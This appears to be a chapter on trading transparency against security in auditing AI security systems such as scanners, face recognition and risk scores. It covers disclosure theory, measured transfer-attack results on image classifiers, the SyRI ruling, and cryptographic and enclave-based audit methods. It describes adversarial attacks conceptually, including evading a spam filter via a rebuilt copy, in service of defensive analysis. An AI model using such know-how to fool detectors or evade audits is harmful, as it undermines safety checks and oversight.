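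Most of the faults that auditors found in British and New York police forces concerned missing logs, training and supervision. Knowing about these faults would hardly help a wanted person evade a camera. The argument that openness helps attackers is much stronger for watchlists, model weights and detection rates for each type of weapon. An operator who refuses an audit because it might help attackers should therefore say which information would help them.

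### Secrets that get out anyway

An audit usually adds only a few people to those who know a secret. Suppose that 200 people at the vendor and the airport know a scanner's weaknesses, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18.1%. Adding three examiners with the same chance of leaking raises it to 18.4%. The real increase could be larger, because an examiner who visits many airports knows the weaknesses of all their scanners, which makes the examiner's laptop an attractive target.

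Attackers can also get information without any audit. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes a face recognition service whose code and training data anyone could obtain because of a misconfigured web service. It also reports that in 2019 researchers studied Cylance's antivirus software and worked out how to make it classify malicious files as harmless.

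Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system must not require secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this principle as "The enemy knows the system being used". In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace how computer security researchers came to accept this view and ask what it implies for AI.

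Kerckhoffs's principle suits ciphers because a cipher has a key. The design can be public as long as the users keep a short secret, which they can replace within minutes if somebody steals it. In a randomised patrol, the day's roster serves as the key. A trained classifier has no equivalent. An attacker who obtains its weights can prepare a white-box attack, and the vendor can replace the weights only by training a new model, which may share the old one's weaknesses. For a scanner vendor, the principle is therefore a goal to work towards, in which the scanner detects a pistol even when a smuggler has a copy of the software. It doesn't show that publishing the software is harmless when the scanner falls short of that goal.

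#### When secrecy works

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a 2004 article by the legal scholar Peter Swire, who tried to reconcile the computer security experts' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the one soldiers learned in the Second World War, "loose lips sink ships". Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Rating each as low or high gives four cases. The examples in the table come from security applications and are not his.

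| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: a police force warns others that a disguise defeats the software they all use | Military: tomorrow's patrol roster |
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: the design of a widely used cipher | Public domain: the fact that an airport has scanners |

Swire thought that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can probe a system repeatedly with little effort or risk. Suppose an attacker needs 100 attempts to find something that gets through. If he can run a malware detector on his own computer, he may finish in minutes, so a leak saves him very little time. If he has to carry suitcases through an airport, with a 5% risk of arrest each time, his chance of completing 100 attempts is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a leak could make the attack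 feasible.

According to Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Swire's model includes a variable, *L*, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Swire ranks his variables only as high or low, so readers can use the model to identify the considerations on each side but not to measure how much one outweighs another.

In *Security & Obscurity*, a mailing-list exchange, Aitel (2004) objected that attackers can run any program as often as they need. Swire replied that they can't if the program runs on someone else's system and they lack continuous access to it. Aitel's objection applies to malware detectors, and Swire's reply applies to baggage scanners and police cameras. An airport therefore has a better reason than an antivirus company to keep its detection rates for each threat secret.

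Swire also found that defenders gain little from public disclosure if they know who their allies are and can order them to fix a problem, as an army can. Defenders gain more from disclosure when a product has many unknown users. A laboratory that finds a weakness in software used by 43 police forces can warn them all privately, but an antivirus company with millions of customers can't warn them without also warning attackers.

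Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes a later article in which Swire separated the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. In the Bridges case, the vendor withheld details of its training data because they were commercially sensitive. A vendor may cite the threat of terrorism to protect a commercial secret, so an examiner should ask how an attacker would use the information.

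### What knowledge is worth to an attacker

Knowledge of a model and its data clearly helps attackers. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with complete knowledge. But an audit report may disclose far less than an attacker would need for complete knowledge.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures how much it helps an attacker to know whether an image classifier has a defence against manipulated images, such as special training. In the experiments, the attacker prepares a transfer attack and must choose a substitute model with or without a defence.

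They ran nine such transfer attacks on 181 models, using 18 as substitutes and the rest as targets. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand categories. The table gives the average share of images that the targets misclassified. The ranges cover three defended substitutes of different strengths.

| Target | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
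|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 20.70% to 28.21% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 19.43% to 21.28% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 29.58% to 32.38% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 31.75% to 32.72% |

Attackers did better when their substitute model matched the target in being defended or undefended. Against undefended targets, an undefended substitute caused 49.20 percentage points more errors than the most effective defended substitute on CIFAR-10, and 25.05 points more on ImageNet. Against defended targets, even the least effective defended substitute caused more errors than an undefended one, by 4.61 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 points on ImageNet.

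These averages also show that having a defence matters much more than hiding it. A defended CIFAR-10 model whose attacker guesses correctly gets about a fifth of the images wrong, while an undefended one gets more than three-quarters wrong. The large gaps therefore matter mainly to operators who run undefended models, which a security operator should not do.

#### The defender's choice as a game

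To find out what disclosure costs, Fenaux and colleagues treated the two choices as a game in which the attacker wants as many errors as possible and the defender as few. These are the error rates for one of the strongest attacks, VNI-FGSM:

| Attacker's substitute | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
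| Undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 29.82% | 29.47% | 34.84% | 36.41% |

On CIFAR-10, the defended model is better for the defender whatever the attacker does. The attacker can work this out, so he uses a defended substitute, and the defender's model misclassifies 29.47% of the images. The error rate is the same if the defender announces its choice.

On ImageNet, the defender has a reason to be unpredictable. If it always uses a defended model, the attacker matches it and causes 36.41% errors. The defender could do slightly better by surprising him with an undefended model (34.84%), but if he expected that, he would cause 58.16%. So the defender does best to choose at random. Let *q* be the probability that it uses a defended model. The attacker can't gain by preferring either substitute when

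58.16(1 − *q*) + 30.01*q* = 34.84(1 − *q*) + 36.41*q*,

which gives *q* = 0.785 and an error rate of 36.07%. If the defender has to disclose which model it is running, its best choice is the defended one, and the error rate rises to 36.41%. Disclosure costs it 0.34 percentage points.

As in the patrol game, the defender could still publish the probability without harm, and would be worse off only if it disclosed the result of the draw.

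Relying on secrecy can also raise the defender's error rate. If the attacker always finds out which model is running, the randomising defender's error rate is 0.215 × 58.16 + 0.785 × 36.41 = 41.1%, about 4.7 percentage points higher than if the defender openly used a defended model every time. If the attacker doesn't find out, randomising lowers the error rate by 0.34 points. Randomising is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of the attacker finding out is below about 7%.

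Across the nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. In those 11 cases, the attacker gained an average of 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues report the same averages in a shorter version of the paper. An attacker who can choose the best of the nine attacks gains nothing from disclosure on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

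Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security even when the defender reveals something as minor as whether a system has a defence. The results support that, but the harm is small partly because a sensible attacker would already assume that a security system has one. Publishing a model's weights or a list of the weapons it misses could do far more harm, so the experiment does not set an upper limit on the harm from disclosure.

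It also used benchmark photographs, altered digitally in ways too small for a person to notice. In this kind of attack, the substitute model and the target typically learn from the same public images, whereas a smuggler probably has no access to the images used to train an airport's scanner. The defender had only two options. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that secrecy would help more if the defender mixed several different defences, but they did not test this.

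#### What explanations give away

An explanation usually contains more information than a decision. Suppose a traveller risk score starts from a fixed number and adds points for each of twenty yes-or-no facts about a booking. If the agency tells a traveller only whether it flagged him, he gets one yes-or-no answer per booking. If it tells him his total score, he gets one equation per booking, and he would need 21 suitable bookings to work out the starting number and all the points. If it sends every traveller a complete list of the points for each fact, he can learn them all from one letter.

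Raff and colleagues report a similar case involving a security product, a Proofpoint spam filter that added metadata to the emails it handled. Researchers used this metadata to build a copy of the filter, then used the copy to develop an attack that got past the original. The metadata revealed more than a bare decision would have, even though it was not written to explain decisions to users. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the attack did not target other parts of the company's detection system. For face recognition, they suggest that a service should return only "match" or "no match".

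Explanations of a large neural network probably help attackers less than explanations of a simple scoring system, because each describes only one input and can mislead attackers as well as examiners. Simple scoring systems carry the greatest risk, but they are also the ones that can give a wrongly flagged traveller an explanation he can use. An agency can limit the damage by giving an examiner the full list of reasons and each traveller only those in his own case. A group of attackers could still learn more of the list by pooling the reasons they receive.

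### What scrutiny gains

Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-designed system can make it harder to attack. They object to relying on secrecy because it can give the owner a false sense of security and, over time, leads to worse designs, since fewer people find mistakes and nobody else learns from them. They also point out that a flaw exists before anyone reports it. If a researcher finds that a hat defeats a camera and stays silent, a burglar may still find the same flaw.

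Fenaux and colleagues' work shows what outsiders can find. Researchers had published dozens of defended models that anyone could download and attack. Earlier tests of transfer attacks had used only undefended substitutes, which made the defences look stronger than they were. When the attacker could choose any substitute, the best attack caused 3.73 times as many additional errors on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as many on ImageNet. A defender who trusted the earlier tests would have overestimated its security by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10, much more than the fraction of a point by which disclosure usually weakened a defence in the same study.

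Hall and colleagues quote the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. Many people may want to study a popular antivirus program, but fewer will volunteer to study the scanner software used at a dozen airports, so publishing the scanner code might help a few determined attackers and hardly anyone else. A paid examiner with full access would probably find more flaws in it than volunteers would.

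Disclosure can also be staged. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher tells the developer about a flaw privately and publishes it after allowing time for repairs. Hall and colleagues say that security researchers broadly favour some form of this over immediate publication, though they still argue about the details. The delay weakens the argument against audits, because the developer can fix the flaw before attackers learn about it.

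#### Can anyone repair a trained model?

This arrangement assumes that the developer can fix the flaw. In ordinary software, a programmer can often find the faulty lines, rewrite them and send customers an update. A neural network has no such lines to rewrite because its behaviour depends on millions of weights at once. The developer usually has to train it on examples of the attack and hope that what it learns generalises beyond them.

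In the X-ray study, training the detector on an attack helped it resist that attack, but its score stayed well below normal. According to Raff and colleagues, training a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one, and the robust model is usually less accurate. At an airport, the retrained detector must also pass its tests again before anyone may use it.

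Hall and colleagues note a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security in this respect, since a biologist who describes how to make a virus more dangerous can't issue a patch for it. They also see a problem with AI that has no good parallel in security research. Developers train models to score well on some measure, and once people know the measure, they may game it until it is of little use. The border agency that announced it would question cash buyers of one-way tickets would have this problem.

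A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system may not know whom they should tell. If a flaw in a face recognition model lets outsiders recover photographs from its training data, for example, the developer, the owner of the photographs and the people in them all have reason to know, but their interests may conflict.

Repairs to a model are slower and less complete than repairs to software, which is a good reason to wait longer before publishing a flaw. For some physical equipment, it may be better never to publish the details. Looking for flaws is still worthwhile, because an operator who knows about a weakness can often act without changing the model. For example, if certain metal objects confuse a baggage scanner, the airport can tell its staff the same day to open every bag that contains one.

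### When hiding the rule causes mistakes

Hiding a rule may also make the operator's own decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies decisions such as credit scoring, in which people change their behaviour to get a better result. If the rule is secret, people try to learn it and game what they think it is. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the prediction error of a classifier designed to account for gaming when it is secret, minus its error when it is public. The paper gives a condition under which this price is positive, and recommends transparency in that case.

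For example, suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a bank wants to accept everyone with a true score of at least 50, and each applicant can raise their apparent score by up to 10 points. If the bank announces a pass mark of 60, applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 raise their apparent scores to 60 and pass. Nobody with a true score below 50 can reach the mark, so the bank makes no mistakes.

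Now the bank keeps the pass mark secret and the applicants guess that it is 50. Those who score between 50 and 60 think they have already passed and do nothing. The bank rejects them all, and these mistakes make up 10% of all cases, so the price of opacity is 10 percentage points. It would be zero if the applicants guessed correctly.

The example assumes that people can change their scores only so far, and that the bank knows the limit. Some security systems are like this, since a traveller can't easily invent ten years of ordinary trips. But a smuggler can cheaply buy a return ticket or pay by card, and if the score uses only facts like these, no pass mark will separate him from an honest passenger. The result of Ghalme and colleagues is therefore a reason to publish rules based on facts that are hard to fake, and perhaps to stop using facts that are easy to fake.

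### Defences outside the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need models that withstand manipulation, because they can manage attacks more cheaply through the design of the system around the model. If they are right, disclosing a model's weaknesses would also matter less. The operator could limit who may query the model, ask for a second form of identification, or retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. The operator could also have people audit a random sample of the model's decisions, which would itself be a defence because it limits how common undetected attacks can be.

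Raff and colleagues discuss a hat with a printed pattern that stops software from recognising the wearer's face. They point out that the attack worked much less well on other models, and that wearing the hat in front of a guard may attract more attention than it avoids. In another of their cases, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a tax office's face check and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues think requiring people to register in person would have been a better remedy than a stronger face recognition model.

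They support the general claim with a calculation. Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of its cases are attacks, and every attack on it succeeds. Suppose also that attacks on a robust model never work, so it makes only its ordinary errors, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worth using only if its accuracy is at least 95% − 0.95 × 1% = 94.05%, because below that the company makes more mistakes overall. The comparison leaves out the cost of training.

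The assumption that all errors cost the same is wrong for an airport, and Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may cost far more than an ordinary error. Take the earlier airport, where ten passengers in a million carry a threat, and suppose that all ten try to deceive the scanner. If the robust model is one percentage point less accurate, it is worth using when a successful attack costs at least

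(0.99999 × 0.01) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.94) ≈ 1,060

times as much as an ordinary error. Nearly all the ordinary errors are needless bag searches, and a bomb on an aeroplane costs vastly more than 1,060 of those.

The paper's conclusion also has exceptions that cover many security applications. The paper recommends work on robust models for governments and their suppliers, for organisations that offer attackers a high reward, and for companies whose models go into other companies' products. It also describes robust methods as one of the few real options when attackers can take apart a detector on their own computers. An online shop could reasonably follow the paper's title, but the exceptions may apply to a border agency or an antivirus company.

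Raff works for CrowdStrike, which sells security software, but did the work for this paper at Booz Allen Hamilton, the consultancy where Farris works. Benaroch works for Syracuse University. Companies that sell detectors benefit if customers accept models that attackers can fool, and consultancies sell the kind of risk assessment that the paper recommends. These affiliations don't make the argument wrong, but they are relevant because many of the paper's estimates of the likelihood of attacks rest on the authors' judgement.

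### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch case at the start of this section concerned SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which the government used to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The software linked files from several public bodies and could draw on 17 categories of data. It gave people points for each risk indicator, with more points for less probable ones, and flagged anyone whose total reached a cut-off. Civil society groups argued that it violated the right to private life.

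The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that the government had good reason to fight fraud, which cost hundreds of millions of euros by uncontested estimates, and did not reject the use of software like SyRI in principle. But the government had not disclosed SyRI's risk model or indicators, arguing that citizens could adjust their conduct if it did. The judges therefore could not check the government's claim that SyRI used a simple decision tree. They also could not tell whether the indicators worked against poor people or immigrants, which was a concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. People were not automatically told that SyRI had flagged them, although the authorities could keep the report for two years.

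The court found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and ruled that it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

Human Rights Watch (2020) read the ruling as saying that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked. That is a fair summary of the outcome, but it may suggest that the judges investigated the risk of gaming and found it small. The court set out the State's reason for secrecy, called the decision a deliberate choice, and turned to what it could not verify as a result. It did not need to estimate how many people would cheat if they knew the indicators, because its question was whether the safeguards were good enough, and secrecy prevented it from finding out.

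The ruling gives only limited support for full publication. The State had not given even the judges information they could verify, so they did not have to decide whether a confidential inspection would have been enough. An inspection could have settled whether SyRI used a decision tree and whether it discriminated. But it would not have addressed another of the court's concerns, which was how people could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing what had caused it.

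The State's fear that people would adjust their conduct is also in tension with a legal test that the court described but did not apply. Under that test, a law that interferes with private life must be clear enough for people to regulate their conduct by it. A benefit recipient who learns that SyRI looks for couples registered at separate addresses might tell the authorities about her partner, as the law requires, or she might hide him more carefully. The government could not say whether secrecy reduced fraud without knowing how many people would do each.

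## How a system can be audited without being published

A confidential inspection of SyRI's risk model would have required benefit claimants to trust the inspector rather than the ministry. The public has to take something on trust in every audit of a secret system, but how much depends on the audit method.

### Examiners, tiers, summaries and delays

A vetted examiner is an outsider whom the operator allows to see its secrets. In many American jurisdictions, for example, officials may use voting software only after a federal commission has tested and certified it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) note in *Accountable Algorithms* that officials have often used newer, uncertified versions to get new functions or repairs. Voters therefore have to trust that the examiner is skilled and honest, and that the machine in the polling station runs the version the examiner saw.

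Tiered access lets different people see different parts of the confidential information about a system. The EU court's ruling on passenger records uses this approach, as does the EU's non-public register of police and border systems. Passengers have to trust that people with more access use it, because an authority may have the right to inspect every database without ever inspecting one.

An official body can also publish a summary of secret tests, as Congress's auditors did for American airport detectors that no longer met classified standards, but readers have to trust the auditors' choice of what to leave out.

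Delayed disclosure suits information that needs to stay secret only for a limited time. Courts keep surveillance orders secret so that the target doesn't discover and sabotage the investigation. That reason usually no longer applies once the investigation ends. Until then, the public has to trust the court and trust that somebody will eventually unseal the order. According to *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, one judge proposed a public cover sheet with a few facts about each case. Outsiders could then at least count the sealed cases and ask about any that stay sealed for years.

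All four arrangements fail if the operator shows the examiner altered records or different software. Cryptography makes both kinds of cheating harder.

### Logs that reveal alterations

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it.

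Suppose an airport logs three bags with scanner scores of 12, 85 and 20, and gives each entry a fingerprint. To keep the arithmetic simple, the fingerprint is the last two digits of 7 × (score + previous fingerprint). The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so its fingerprint is 7 × 12 = 84. For the second, 7 × (85 + 84) = 1,183, which gives 83. For the third, 7 × (20 + 83) = 721, which gives 21. That evening the airport sends the last fingerprint, 21, to an examiner.

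The second bag set off an alarm, but a screener waved it through, and police later found a knife in it. To protect the screener, his supervisor changed the bag's score from 85 to 35 to make it look as if the scanner had missed the knife.

| Entry | Original score | Original fingerprint | Altered score | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 84 | 12 | 84 |
| 2 | 85 | 83 | 35 | 33 |
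| 3 | 20 | 21 | 20 | 71 |

If she changes only the score, it no longer matches the fingerprint next to it. If she also recalculates the fingerprints, the last one becomes 71, which doesn't match the 21 the examiner has.

She could cheat this simple version by also changing the third score to 70, which brings the last fingerprint back to 21. A widely used hash function has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and she would have no practical way to find such a correction. But she could rewrite the whole log undetected if nobody outside the airport held a fingerprint to compare it with.

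Checking a long chain is slow because the examiner has to go through every entry. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* describes a tree instead. The software hashes the records, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint covers the entire log. In a log of a million entries, about 20 fingerprints are enough to show that a particular entry is there. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* uses a tree to check an untrusted operator, who has to prove that individual entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with the one auditors saw earlier.

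These methods can't show that an event never entered the log. If the supervisor had disconnected the logging computer while the second bag went through, the log would contain two bags and every fingerprint would be correct. Numbering the entries would not help, because the computer assigns the numbers as it writes them. Crosby and Wallach's design protects only events logged before the logger was compromised, and it assumes that whoever sends the events is honest. To discover the missing bag, an examiner needs a separate count, perhaps from a sensor on the conveyor belt. Even a separate count would not have revealed the face search that a fire department official ran for the New York investigator, because that search did not go through the police system.

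### Committing to a rule in advance

A log can show that nobody has changed the record of a decision, but not that the operator chose the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect. To prove the order of events, Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments, which they compare to sealed envelopes. The operator combines a file with a random opening key and publishes a fingerprint of the two together. Outsiders can't work out the file from the fingerprint, and the operator can't later produce a different file that matches it.

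The random key is necessary because some secrets are easy to guess. If an airport published only the hash of its search rate, anyone could hash every whole percentage from 1 to 100 and see which one matched.

The airport that searches 8% of passengers at random needs a way to prove that its draw is fair. It can make the draw checkable as follows:

1. The evening before, it chooses a secret number (the seed), say 58, and publishes a commitment to the seed and the rule. Under the rule, the software adds the seed, a public number and the last two digits of the booking number, and keeps the last two digits of the sum. It selects the passenger if the result is below 8.
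2. In the morning, an outside body draws the public number, say 31.
3. The software applies the rule. A passenger whose booking number ends in 16 gets 58 + 31 + 16 = 105, or 5, so the software selects her. One whose number ends in 74 gets 163, or 63, and is free to go.
4. After the last flight, the airport publishes the seed, the rule and the opening key, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

If an officer searches a passenger the draw did not select, he can't claim that the computer chose her. Publishing the seed a day after the draw doesn't help smugglers, because the next day's draw uses a new one.

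A real system would use a hash function instead of addition. With the addition in this example, a smuggler who saw the software select someone whose number ended in 16 would know that the seed was between 53 and 60, and could send a courier whose booking number was safe.

The public number prevents the airport from choosing a seed that selects a particular person. Without it, the airport would need only about a dozen tries, on average, to find a seed that selected her. Her booking number also has to be fixed before the draw, or staff could give her one that the rule selects. This requirement is awkward for people who book on the day.

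Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing several sources of randomness because participants may distrust any one of them. They give the example of an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the computer that controlled the draw and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

"Accountable Algorithms" proposes a similar design for the lottery through which the United States grants 50,000 immigrants a year permanent residence. The lottery's software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could reproduce a draw. The 2012 lottery initially produced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management.

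An agency that scores travellers for risk doesn't want to publish its scoring rule, even after a decision. It can instead make separate cryptographic commitments to the rule, the traveller's data and the decision, which fix each one without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that applying the rule to the data produces the decision, without revealing the rule or the data. If the traveller sues, a court can still order the agency to reveal what it committed to.

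Kroll and colleagues call the resulting property procedural regularity, meaning that the operator announced a set of rules and applied them consistently. An operator can still commit to nonsense or destroy the opening key, but an examiner will notice that the commitment does not open, and a court can assume that the contents would have counted against the operator. It is harder to prove that the list of participants is complete and genuine. At the airport, a corrupt employee could leave a friend out of the draw, and the calculation would still be correct for everyone else.

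### Proofs about a hidden model

To prove that a neural network produced a certain output, the operator writes the network's calculation as equations and commits to the weights and intermediate results. The checker then tests the equations at random points. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the operator's line agrees with the correct one at a point chosen at random from a billion, it is almost certainly the correct line. The real equations describe more complicated curves, but two different curves still agree at relatively few points. Random masking prevents the tested values from revealing the weights.

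*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs in two steps. The developer first publishes commitments to its training data and model weights, with a proof that training on those data produced those weights. An outsider then requests an audit, which can be any calculation on the data and weights. The developer runs it privately and publishes the result with a proof that it is correct.

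The tests used small MobileNet v2 image classifiers and a small film recommendation model. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. An audit of 1,020 flower photographs for copyrighted images cost $108, and an audit of the photographs' demographic make-up would cost the same. Testing how the recommender would behave if its inputs changed cost $8,456, because the developer had to prove the training twice.

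None of these models did security work. The method also reveals the network's architecture, though not its weights, and gives no protection if somebody has corrupted the training data. The vendor in the Bridges case refused to describe its training photographs in detail. A face recognition vendor could use this method to prove how many women were in its training set without showing the photographs, but the count would rely on the labels the vendor had attached to them.

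#### Costs in 2025 and 2026

Language models are much larger. *ZKTorch* (2025) reported 1,398 seconds to prove a calculation by GPT-J, a model with about six billion parameters (weights), down from 8,663 seconds with an older way of combining proofs. *DiFR* (November 2025) still called such proofs impractical. It repeated an estimate based on the zkLLM system, which took 803 seconds to prove each run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days.

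That estimate is too pessimistic, because it assumes a new proof for every token. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, count the same 803 seconds as 0.39 seconds per token, since the run covered 2,048 tokens together. Some newer systems also prove a whole reply at once. Proofs of training are still slow, though. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of a common kind of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

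*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a 32-billion-parameter model's computation of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. An airport that screened 20,000 bags a day and proved every decision would produce that many in a day. The method therefore suits public models, or private ones whose examiner is allowed to see the weights.

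Sable also requires the operator to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In one test, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. An operator that wanted these proofs would have to repeat its other tests on the whole-number version.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic that does hide the weights and works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters. It handles about 111 tokens a second when it processes 24 windows of text together, but by default each proof checks only the token that follows the window. This is a competitor's description, since Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, which developed Sable.

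Faster methods provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its check with zkLLM, which needed 388 seconds for a seven-billion-parameter model. The new check commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, but it relies on an assumption, supported by experiments, that different models leave distinguishable traces. It therefore protects less well against an attacker who looks for a model with a similar trace.

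A baggage scanner's model is usually far smaller than any of these language models. Suppose a proof takes a minute per bag. Proving 20,000 decisions a day would take 333 hours of computing, or about 14 machines running all day. The airport could instead commit to each decision when making it, then prove 100 that an examiner picks at random that evening. If the airport had secretly used a smaller model for 5% of bags, the examiner's chance of missing every substitution would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The examiner would almost certainly miss a substitution that affected only one bag.

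### Audits inside protected hardware

An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. Its memory is encrypted, and a chip signs a statement of which software is running inside, using a key that nobody can extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves in three steps:

1. If the model is too large to test, an enclave makes a smaller version with less precise weights, and a signed statement links the fingerprints of the two versions.
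2. The vendor sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score, with a signed statement that links it to the fingerprints of the model and the test.
3. When people later use the model, it runs in an enclave too, and each answer comes with a statement that it is from the model with that score.

A laboratory could use the second step to test a scanner on secret images of weapons. The vendor would not see the images, so it could not train the scanner on them, and the laboratory would not see the weights. In principle, the test could include a white-box search for failures, because the test program runs next to the model. The laboratory would learn how often the search succeeded without obtaining the weights. Schnabl and colleagues tried only ordinary language model tests.

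Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip, or about 48 times as much. The paper

 reports a ratio of 21.7, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The researchers expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they did not build that version.

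Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, from 58.9% of questions correct to 51.4%. A signed link between the small model and the full one therefore proves where the small one came from, but not that the two behave alike. An attacker could look for inputs that only the full model gets wrong.

Everyone involved has to trust the hardware manufacturer, in this case Amazon. A manufacturer that misused its signing keys could vouch for a test that never took place. Schnabl and colleagues also cite several published attacks on enclaves from other manufacturers. They suggest running the same audit on hardware from several companies, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But the vendor's weights and the laboratory's images would be in several enclaves, and an attacker would need to break only one to steal them.

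A signed fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which fingerprint to expect. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) warns of a conflict of interest if the agency that runs a system also keeps the list of approved versions, and favors having an independent body, such as a regulator, keep it. For baggage scanners, the laboratory that tested each version could keep the list. A similar list might have exposed the uncertified voting software if someone had checked the software's fingerprint against it before polling day.

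### What each method proves

| Method | The operator used the same model | It followed the rule | A test score is genuine | What the public must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted examiner | During the inspection | In the cases examined | If the examiner ran the test | The examiner |
| Hash-chained log | No | No | No, only that nobody changed the recorded score | The devices that write the log, and whoever holds the outside fingerprint |
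| Commitment, opened later | If an examiner reruns the decisions | If an examiner reruns the decisions | If an examiner reruns the test | The examiner, unless the operator opens it to everyone |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |
| Protected hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | The manufacturer |

The three "yes" answers for proofs and for hardware cover only the calculations the operator submits and the data used in them. If someone feeds the scanner an old image of a harmless bag, the operator can prove that the right model correctly cleared that image while a pistol goes through. An examiner would have to check the camera, cables and staff by ordinary inspection.

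A zero-knowledge proof can show that an operator followed a rule even if the rule is bad. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes proofs that let the public check whether a government's secret records comply with secret rules. These proofs would still be valid if one of the rules discriminated against immigrants. Proofs can establish some facts about fairness, for example that a traveller's score would be the same if the agency changed only her recorded sex. But Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, that the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code, so technical tools alone can't rule it out. A border agency could prove that it ignored nationality and still rely on travel routes used mostly by people from one country.

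These methods also cannot show that a test resembled real attacks. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest, with a proof that lets an auditor check properties of a finished language model without repeating its training. Xia and colleagues say it certifies a result on inputs the auditor chooses, and report a time of 131 seconds for the parts of a 13-billion-parameter model's calculation that it covers. The auditor could choose difficult inputs, but would still have to think of them. A laboratory could prove that a scanner's score on 300 ordinary suitcases was genuine, but the airport would still need an adaptive test to find weaknesses like those in the X-ray study.
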